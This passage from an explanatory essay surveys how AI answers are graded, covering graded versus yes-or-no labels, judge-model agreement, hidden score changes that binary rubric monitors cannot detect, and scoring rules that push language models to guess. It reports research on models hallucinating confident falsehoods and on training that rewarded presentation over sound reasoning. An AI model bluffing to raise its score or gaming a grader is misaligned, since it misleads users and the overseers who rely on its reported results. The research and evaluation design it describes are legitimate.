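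These are worst cases, and the problem may be much smaller with ordinary data. It is also debatable whether the average is the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and counting strong preferences fully would give those people more influence.

### The noise in graded labels

Many developers have avoided graded labels because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81% of the time. If one person uses "much better" to mean little more than "better" and another almost never uses it, a loss that triples the weight of "much better" labels will partly give more influence to people who exaggerate.

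*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured how much differences in people's use of a rating scale matter, using 1,394 people who had scored answers from 0 to 100. When a single formula converted rewards into scores for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Giving each person their own starting point and spread, both adjusted toward the group's average, reduced the error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points. So people do use the scale differently, but correcting for this removes only a small part of the error. The correction did not change how often the model picked the preferred answer, because shifting or stretching someone's scale almost never changes the order of their scores.

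People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons they had first labelled "slightly better" (59%), which implies that they did so in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The sample is tiny, but we'd expect a difference in this direction if the labels contain some information about strength of preference.

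Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern in thousands of labels from HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's label at a time and looked at the pairs where the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer. The left-out annotator agreed 96% of the time when those preferences were weak, and always when they were moderate or strong. Khorasani and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the steps between the labels are equal, which weights of 1, 2 and 3 assume.

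Whitfill and Slocum tested whether graded labels help despite their noise. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, which took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. The same people also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts picked the model the person preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on their choices between answers. The two methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases, and training on the amounts picked the right model in 92% of those.

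This is good evidence that the amounts contain more signal than noise, at least within one person's answers. Comparing amounts between people is harder, because a rich person may offer more for an improvement they care about less. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much people care overall.

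Developers can also look for signs of how strong a preference is that people don't have to report. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest response times, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks each person's comparisons only against that person's other comparisons. In simulations, it matched plain Bradley–Terry training while using only 61% to 83% as much data. A reward model trained this way can learn that Ann cares more about one pair of answers than another, but not whether she cares more than Bob does.

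## Whether yes-or-no questions or scales give more reliable judgments

If Ann gives an answer 4 out of 5 and Bob gives it 3, they may disagree about the answer or only mean different things by a 4. Supporters argue that yes-or-no questions leave less room for such differences in meaning. A scale carries more information, but only if graders use it consistently.

Suppose the quality of a set of essays follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 marks. A perfectly applied yes-or-no verdict with its cutoff at the mean keeps 64% of the variance in quality. Marks with a random error of standard deviation s keep 100 / (100 + s²) of it, which equals 64% when s is about 7.6. The grader's errors would therefore have to be about three quarters as large as the real differences between essays before the scale lost its advantage.

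This estimate favors yes-or-no questions because it assumes that every grader applies the same standard for passing. A strict grader who takes five marks off every essay will probably also fail some essays that a lenient grader would pass.

### Agreement on two grades and on three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some striking figures in favour of yes-or-no grading. Its benchmark has 101 questions for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, with about 26 criteria per question. Nine people and three judge models graded 303 reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For the yes-or-no results, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

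Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the people and the judge models with macro-F1. For each grade, F1 combines the share of a judge model's uses of that grade that were correct with the share of the people's uses that the model matched. Macro-F1, the average over the grades, was between 0.717 and 0.760 with two grades and between 0.527 and 0.567 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

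Part of this gap is due to chance. A judge model that assigned grades at random, in the same proportions as the people did, would have an expected macro-F1 of about 1 divided by the number of grades.

| | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Expected from random grading | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Share of the possible improvement over chance | 46% | 32% |

Allowing for chance narrows the gap from about 19 percentage points to about 14, so chance explains some of the difference but not most of it.

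A bigger problem is that nobody in this comparison answered a yes-or-no question. Merging two grades removes every disagreement between those grades, so exact agreement can't fall, even if the graders are no more consistent. Under macro-F1, confusing "satisfied" with "partially satisfied" also counts as no better than confusing it with "not satisfied".

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check because it scores the same grades both on a scale and as yes-or-no verdicts. The benchmark tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, either by bringing irrelevant memories into an answer (leakage) or by deferring to the user's beliefs (sycophancy). A person and a judge model each rated about 50 answers of each kind from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as a failure.

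| | Exact agreement, five points | Exact agreement, pass or fail | Kappa, five points | Kappa, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 54% | 79% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | 54% | 78% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The five-point version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With two grades, all disagreements are the same size, so the same formula becomes ordinary kappa.

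Pass-or-fail grading looks much more reliable than a finer scale when measured by exact agreement, but less reliable when measured by kappa, and both statistics correctly describe the same ratings. Pass or fail is the better choice if the goal is for two graders to give the same answer the same label, but merging the grades loses information about which answers are worse than others. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one human annotator and about 100 answers, but the reversal shows how much the choice of statistic can matter.

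The result of merging grades also depends on where the middle grade goes. When Sharma and colleagues counted partial success as failure, the scores of the three AI systems fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judge models, counted every half grade as correct, and the correlation between the judges' old and new rankings was only 0.03. The paper treats this as a reason to keep three grades. However, its rule rewards any judge that often gives a half, so the result is stronger evidence against that rule than against yes-or-no grading in general.

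### Narrower questions or fewer grades

Better evidence for yes-or-no questions comes from studies that asked graders such questions. Chen and colleagues describe two. In a 2026 study, Mallinar and colleagues replaced rating scales for health answers with narrower yes-or-no criteria and kept only those relevant to each question, and agreement between graders improved significantly. Cook and colleagues found that people's grades agreed substantially more when they had a yes-or-no checklist for each instruction.

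These results are encouraging, but the researchers changed both the breadth of the question and the number of possible answers. "How complete is this advice, from 1 to 5?" is a broad question with five possible answers, while "Does the advice mention the side effects?" is narrow and has two. Graders may agree more on the narrow question because they know what to look for, and a narrow question could also have a graded answer, such as "fully", "partly" or "not at all".

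Narrow questions also have a drawback, because a judge given only one criterion can easily miss that an answer leaves out something important. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhang in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judge models that graded the whole answer against a detailed rubric did better than those that checked one item at a time.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia extracted yes-or-no principles from people's written comments on AI answers, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. It outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data, and scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models. After training, users can also choose which principle they care about.

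This is an advantage over asking only which answer is better. But a Bradley–Terry model learns from choices without the reasons for them, so the improvement may come from specifying the reason rather than from the yes-or-no format. A model trained on 1-to-5 ratings of the same principles would be a fairer comparison.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a rating scale. Their best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, relative to using judge models that rated each answer. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.39. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may partly explain why the gain was larger there.

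The experiment mainly tested whether a rubric helps. One of the rubric methods ended with a rating from 1 to 10, so a rubric and a scale can be used together. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped smaller judge models agree better with human preferences and reduced the differences between small and large judges, which suggests that weak judges benefit most from being told what to look for.

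### Three, five or more points

Researchers who favour scales have mostly compared one scale with another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality.

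Agreement between the models and the people, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This correlation falls if the models rank the items differently from the people or give consistently higher or lower scores. The 0–5 scale also had the smallest average error as a share of its range, at 11.1%, compared with 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100.

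This doesn't show that five or six grades are better than a hundred, because everyone could use fractions. A grader who thought 74 out of 100 was right could give 3.7 out of 5. The choice of numbers seems to have changed how people or models graded, but that has little to do with how many grades there were. There was also no yes-or-no condition.

The task affected agreement much more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for judging open-ended chatbot answers. The 0–10 scale did worst overall but best on chatbot answers. A slightly better scale is therefore unlikely to produce good agreement on a question that people and models understand differently.

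Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, varied the number of grades. Seven judge models rated chatbot replies using four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The researchers used a version of Pearson's model with several cutoffs to estimate the quality of each reply from these ratings. They then calculated the reliability of the estimates, meaning the share of their variance that reflected differences between replies.

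The table gives the average reliability over the seven judges.

| Criterion | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Going from a three-point scale to a five-point scale helped on every criterion, while going from five points to seven had mixed effects. The first improvement is close to what arithmetic alone would predict, since three categories can keep about 80% of the variance in a normally distributed score and five can keep about 90%. This suggests that the judges could repeat their finer grades when the prompt changed slightly. If they had chosen at random between neighbouring grades, the extra points would have helped less.

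Choi and colleagues didn't compare the three scales by how well they matched human ratings. A judge model that always scores long replies higher could be very reliable in this sense and still be wrong. The same replies were also judged on two yes-or-no criteria, with average reliabilities of 0.72 for whether a reply was grounded in the facts and 0.45 for whether it was understandable. Both figures are lower than those for the scales, but the scales measured different qualities. If almost every reply is understandable, even a reliable yes-or-no judge has few differences to find.

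Pulipaka and colleagues also tried scales of five to ten points before choosing one for their benchmark. Three judge models rated 30 samples, and all three gave the same grade 40% of the time on the five-point scale but only 13% of the time on the ten-point scale. Exact agreement is less likely by chance when there are more grades, but the five-point scale also had the smallest spread of ratings relative to its length. With so few samples, these results give a reason to avoid very long scales but don't prove that five points is best.

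*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that lets one rubric contain yes-or-no, graded and unordered criteria. In a test on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, a judge model's verdicts on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, matched the reference labels 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, the judge matched the labels exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one grade 85% to 93% of the time.

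Rao and Callison-Burch warn against taking this as evidence that yes-or-no questions are better, since factual accuracy and helpfulness differ in more than format. They recommend yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible line and graded ones where differences in degree are meaningful. This seems right, and the kappas of 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness support it, although they come from different versions of kappa.

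### How a third grade can reveal a hidden change

Agreement between graders is only one reason to prefer a scale with more grades. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) asks which changes in an AI model's answers a judge could never detect from yes-or-no verdicts, no matter how many answers it graded.

Suppose a judge model has an underlying score for each answer and passes it above 60. Now imagine that every score moves halfway toward 60. An answer at 90 falls to 75, and one at 30 rises to 45. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes. Cole calls any such proportional movement toward or away from the cutoff a stretch:

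new score = cutoff + k × (old score − cutoff), where k is greater than 0

A third grade adds another cutoff. In the table, answers between 40 and 60 are "partly met".

| Old score | New score | Yes-or-no verdict | Three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | no, before and after | not met, then partly met |
| 50 | 55 | no, before and after | partly met, before and after |
| 64 | 62 | yes, before and after | met, before and after |
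| 90 | 75 | yes, before and after | met, before and after |

The third grade shows what happened to the worst answer but not to the best one. To infer the rest, we have to assume a distribution for the scores. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20. About 69% pass, 24% are partly met and 7% are not met. If every score then moves halfway toward the cutoff, the mean becomes 65 and the standard deviation 10. The pass rate is still 69%, but the share not met falls from 7% to 0.6%.

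With one cutoff at 60, we learn only that the mean is half a standard deviation above it, both before and after the change. Adding a second cutoff at 40 lets us work out the standard deviation. Before the change, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the 20 points between them are one standard deviation. Afterwards, they are 0.5 and 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the same 20 points are two standard deviations, and the standard deviation has fallen from 20 to 10.

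Cole proves that this works for a whole rubric if the scores on all the criteria jointly follow a bell curve. With yes-or-no verdicts, each criterion adds a stretch that nobody can detect, even by looking at which criteria pass together, because stretching a criterion's scores doesn't change its correlations with the others. Three grades on a criterion remove its stretch, and a fourth or fifth removes nothing more.

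Without the bell curve, the third grade is less informative. If the best answers fall from 90 to 75 and nothing else changes, the three grades stay the same. More grades would reveal this change, but scores can still move within a grade on any scale with a limited number of grades.

Even exact scores can't always distinguish a real improvement from a judge's error. Suppose better answers usually gain 2 points for accuracy, 3 for thoroughness and 1 for clarity. If a confident tone leads the judge to add the same points, the scores will be the same as for a real improvement. In an example Cole constructed, a real gain and a false one produced identical grades on seven criteria, although the predicted accuracy of the answers differed by 18 percentage points. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as an answer key.

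### What Cole's tests support

Cole trained a small language model on mathematics problems, science problems and medical conversations, using a larger model as the judge. For mathematics and science, the judge used seven criteria, which gave 14 pairs of criterion and subject. Cole fitted bell curves to the scores and stretched each criterion by a factor of 1.5.

All 14 stretches were invisible with two grades and visible with three. The two-grade result follows from the theorem, so it mainly checks the calculation. The more useful result is that 1,024 answers, the number produced in one step of training, were enough for a statistical test with three grades to detect every stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. But the test used the exact distributions of grades before and after the change, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

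These stretches were also artificial. Cole searched the outputs of the training runs for a harmful change that left the pattern of grades looking like ordinary improvement, and found no exact case. In ten runs that rewarded presentation over sound reasoning, the pattern of grades changed in ways that ordinary improvement wouldn't explain. Hidden changes are possible in principle, but there is no evidence yet that normal training produces them.

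Under the model of ordinary improvement, all criteria improve together in fixed proportions as answers get better. On mathematics, the model predicted the changes in grades much better than assuming no change, with an error of 0.12 against 0.32. On the medical conversations, it did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.14 against 0.11. Cole suggests that medical tasks are too varied for one general quality to explain progress. This failure matters because developers most need rubrics for medical advice and other open-ended tasks.

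A third grade also helps only if its cutoffs stay fixed. If the judge becomes more willing to call a poor answer "partly met", the grades change just as they would after a stretch. Cole found that the cutoffs drifted several times more than sampling noise would explain. The original worry about scales, that graders may not use the middle consistently, therefore applies to a third grade too.

### How many items, who grades them and what they ask

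A long rubric can recover much of what its individual verdicts lose. Suppose that several criteria measure the same quality and that graded scores on any two of them correlate 0.30. Splitting both at the mean reduces this to 0.19. If ρ is the correlation between two items, the reliability of the total over n items is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of items | Graded | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
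| 5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 26 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

A scale is much more reliable than a yes-or-no question when there is only one item, but the difference is small with 26 items, about as many as Sharma and colleagues use per question. About nine yes-or-no items are as reliable as five graded ones, so if graders can answer yes or no in half the time, yes-or-no items may be a better use of their time. This comparison assumes that graders would use the scale without extra error, which favours the scale, but it also assumes that all the items measure one quality. Even a reliable total can't show how well an answer met the most important criterion.

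Strict and lenient graders can still disagree when the questions are yes-or-no. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models mark reports by three AI systems on 931 yes-or-no criteria. One judge gave OpenAI's system 62% of the available credit and the other 77%, although both ranked the three systems in the same order. The choice of judge can matter even more. On the artificial conversations, with examples in the prompt, one model matched 60% of the reference labels and another only 19%. A developer should check that the judge can do the task before debating how many grades to use.

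Reliability probably depends most on what the item requires. On the 931 criteria, the two judges disagreed 28% of the time when an item required critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% when it required lists or depth. A grader can check whether an answer "names at least three studies", but whether it "critically analyses the evidence" is a matter of degree, so graders using a yes-or-no form have to invent their own cutoff. Medical examiners make a similar distinction when they use checklists for specific steps and global ratings for the whole consultation.

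None of these studies had the same graders judge the same criteria both as yes-or-no questions and on a scale, with the format chosen at random. Until one does, yes-or-no questions seem a sensible default for facts that a grader can check, especially in a long rubric, and scales of three to five grades for qualities that vary by degree. If it is unclear which kind a criterion is, a developer can ask for three grades and merge two of them later, as Sharma and colleagues did. This takes some extra grading time, but it shows how often the graders chose the middle grade.

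## Right-or-wrong scoring and the loss of stated confidence

A yes-or-no verdict suits an answer that a grader can check against a key, such as a date of birth. But the person or AI model answering may be 95% sure of the date or may be guessing, and a score of 1 or 0 doesn't show which.

This kind of scoring also discourages people from admitting that they don't know. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If p is the chance that a student's best answer is right, then

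expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering never scores worse than leaving a blank, and it scores better on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right. A student asked for a stranger's birthday should write down any date, since a 1 in 365 chance of a point is better than none.

### A penalty for wrong answers

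Examiners can remove this incentive by taking off L points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets

L = t / (1 − t)

The same arithmetic gives courts a standard of proof based on the harm that errors cause. The table shows the expected score for answering; "I don't know" always scores 0.

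| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Students make the same choices if "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. Either way, the examiner learns only whether the student's confidence was above or below t.

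### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. In one example, they asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The paper's explanation has two parts. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection, and some facts in that collection, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers then train the model further, which should teach it to admit ignorance, but they also compare models on tests that reward guessing.

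Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as factual errors, so even there a model may do better by making something up. The paper recommends adding penalties to the main tests and stating them in each question, because a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the others. (It gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

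*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table shows the models' results with a penalty of 1 applied.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
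| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini was wrong nearly four times as often. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it left questions unanswered, not because it was less able to answer them.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, and the system replied "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the same check raised all four scores, including GPT-5's, from 0.18 to 0.30.

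This is good evidence that a developer who looks only at accuracy will reject methods that make a model more honest, but weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. The researchers rescored finished models rather than training new ones under different rules, so we don't know how much hallucination would fall if the tests changed.

### Whether models respond to the stated penalty

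Stating the penalty helps only if models adjust to it. In the *Nature* experiment, they generally declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that four small open models, each tested at three stages of training, barely adjusted to the threshold t. With t at 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when a higher threshold should have raised it. Without the instruction, some models declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence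 stayed the same. One model did this on 40% of the questions.

The models might have lacked a good estimate of how likely they were to be right, so Moon included the probability that a candidate answer was correct in each prompt, along with the answer and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04.

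If a test reports only how often a model abstains, readers could therefore mistake a reaction to the wording for good judgment. Larger models may do better, but not reliably. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even with a threshold of 10%. These results suggest that developers can't get honest behaviour just by describing the penalty in the prompt, though they don't count against using the penalty to score answers.

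Another objection is that people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and add that the harm depends on the context. An invented meaning for an acronym is usually harmless, while an invented weight limit for an elevator could kill somebody. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912". And under their definition of an error, a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely made up.

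### Changes in scoring by late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, responded to the 2025 paper with a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The result runs from −100 to 100.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it got only 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 got 39% right but answered 81% of the rest incorrectly, which works out to a score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

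The company also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking of models. Raschka (2026) added scores from version 5.0 of the index to an online gallery of model designs in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

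These weights discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and declines the rest. Answering one more question would raise its combined score only if its chance of being right were above about 59%. But on four other tests, which make up 45% of the index, a wrong answer or a failed task still scores zero, the same as an honest admission of failure.

Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Under this score, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They consider that threshold too low for some uses but better than no penalty for wrong answers. Readers can't tell from such reports whether a laboratory also penalises wrong answers during training, where the penalty would affect the model's behaviour more directly.

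### Rewarding honest confidence

One way to change the training reward is to treat "I don't know" as a success. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A small model trained this way declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and mostly those it would otherwise have got wrong. But under this rule a model could get the maximum reward by always saying "I don't know". The researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which presumably helped to prevent this.

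Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train the model to state its confidence with each answer. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1:

reward = v − (q − v)²

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the second is the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right.

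| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest figure earns the most. In general, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p.

A model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability, p, which scores p² on average. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence scores 0, even though the stated confidence is perfectly accurate.

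Not every penalty for misplaced confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, common in statistics, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the reward would favour the wrong answer.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on mathematics problems.

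Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for those answers is 0.30. The calibration error is the average of these gaps over all levels of confidence.

| | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
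|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other subjects, after HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Other subjects, after mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy on the subjects used for training. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. With the new reward, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time.

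Under the new method, the model also reasons about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward seems to matter more. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same reasoning reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new method had an error of only 0.09 even when the researchers left out the reasoning at test time.

A separate model trained to predict whether each answer was right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and equally well on mathematics. So some of the confidence lost under right-or-wrong training can be recovered afterwards. The main drawback is that developers have to train and run two large models.

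Stated confidence lets each user apply their own cutoff, as a second surgeon could with a note on how severe a disease is. However, the model's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was above 0.2, which is large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. Moon had a similar problem when converting each model's assessment of its own answers into a probability and applying the cutoff outside the model. A conversion fitted to one set of questions worked poorly on another, and at a threshold of 0.75 it did worse than just letting the models abstain.

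### Well calibrated but still poor

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. If it answers a thousand true-or-false questions at random and states 50% confidence each time, its calibration error will be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Unlike calibration alone, the combined reward distinguishes such models from good ones, because answers with honestly stated confidence receive 0.25 on average at 50% confidence and 0.81 at 90%.

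Low hallucination rates have the same weakness, because a low rate may only mean that a model hardly ever answers. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

A larger limitation is that all these methods need an answer key. Kalai's birthday has a correct date, but there is no key for whether an essay is moving or a consultation was kind. Developers could instead train a judge model on the share of a panel that would pass the essay, much like the soft labels for reward models. The model would then predict people's opinions of the essay, but this wouldn't establish that those opinions were right.

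Even a reliable pass-or-fail answer key wouldn't measure quality. A judge model could be 99% sure that a competent but dull essay deserves to pass, and just as sure about a brilliant one. Both figures could be perfectly calibrated, but a reader would still need a grade to know which essay was better.

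## How people and institutions behave near a cutoff

A school whose reputation depends on its pass rate has little reason to help a pupil turn a dull but passing essay into a brilliant one. Suppose the pass mark on a test is 60, each pupil's scores vary by chance around their own average with a standard deviation of 5, and an hour of tutoring raises that average by 3 points.

| Pupil's average score | Chance of passing | Chance after an hour of tutoring | Gain in percentage points |
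|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 45 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| 57 | 27.4% | 50.0% | 22.6 |
| 70 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 1.8 |
| 85 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

Every pupil improves by the same amount, but only tutoring the pupil at 57 does much for the pass rate.

If the school has ten hours of tutoring and gives one hour each to ten pupils at 57, it can expect about 2.3 extra passes. If it gives all ten hours to one pupil at 30, and each hour still adds 3 points, that pupil reaches an average of 60 and has an even chance of passing, for an expected 0.5 extra passes. After five hours the pupil would be at 45 and still almost certain to fail, so a school that can't provide all ten hours has no reason to start. A government that compared average scores would see no difference between the two plans, because each adds 30 points in total.

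A more accurate test makes the incentive stronger, because the school can better predict who is near the line and so gains more by concentrating on them. If the noise had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 5, an hour would add 7.9 percentage points for the pupil at 57 and 1.3 for the pupil at 30.

### Moving effort, stopping and changing the record

People who care about a cutoff can move their effort to cases near the line, stop working on a case once it is over the line, or change the record so that a case appears to be over it.

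*Left Behind by Design* (2010), by the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, found evidence of the first response in Chicago's public schools. It compared pupils' scores before and after reforms, including the No Child Left Behind Act, that judged schools by how many pupils were proficient. Reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard for proficiency varied between grades and years, and teachers seemed to shift their attention as it changed. This makes it less likely that the pupils in the middle gained only because new lessons suited them.

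A pupil who needs 60 to pass and is sure of getting 70 may do better to stop studying that subject and spend the last week on another. Stopping does harm when the pass mark is lower than the level the pupil will need later, for example in next year's course.

Changing the record does not improve the quality that the cutoff was meant to measure. It is also hard to prove in a single case, because a grader who adds a mark to an essay may honestly believe the essay deserves it. Researchers therefore look for it in large numbers of results.

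### How researchers detect bunching

Bunching is an unexpected pile-up of results just past a cutoff. To measure it, researchers fit a smooth curve to the number of people at each score, leaving out the scores near the cutoff. They then use the curve to estimate how many people would have had those scores if there were no cutoff.

Suppose 65 is a pass, and the curve predicts 100 pupils at each score from 60 to 65. In the actual results, 280 pupils scored between 60 and 64 instead of 500, and 320 scored exactly 65 instead of 100. The 220 pupils missing below the pass mark match the 220 extra at 65, so it looks as though graders raised 44% of the near misses. The method can't identify which of the pupils at 65 should have failed.

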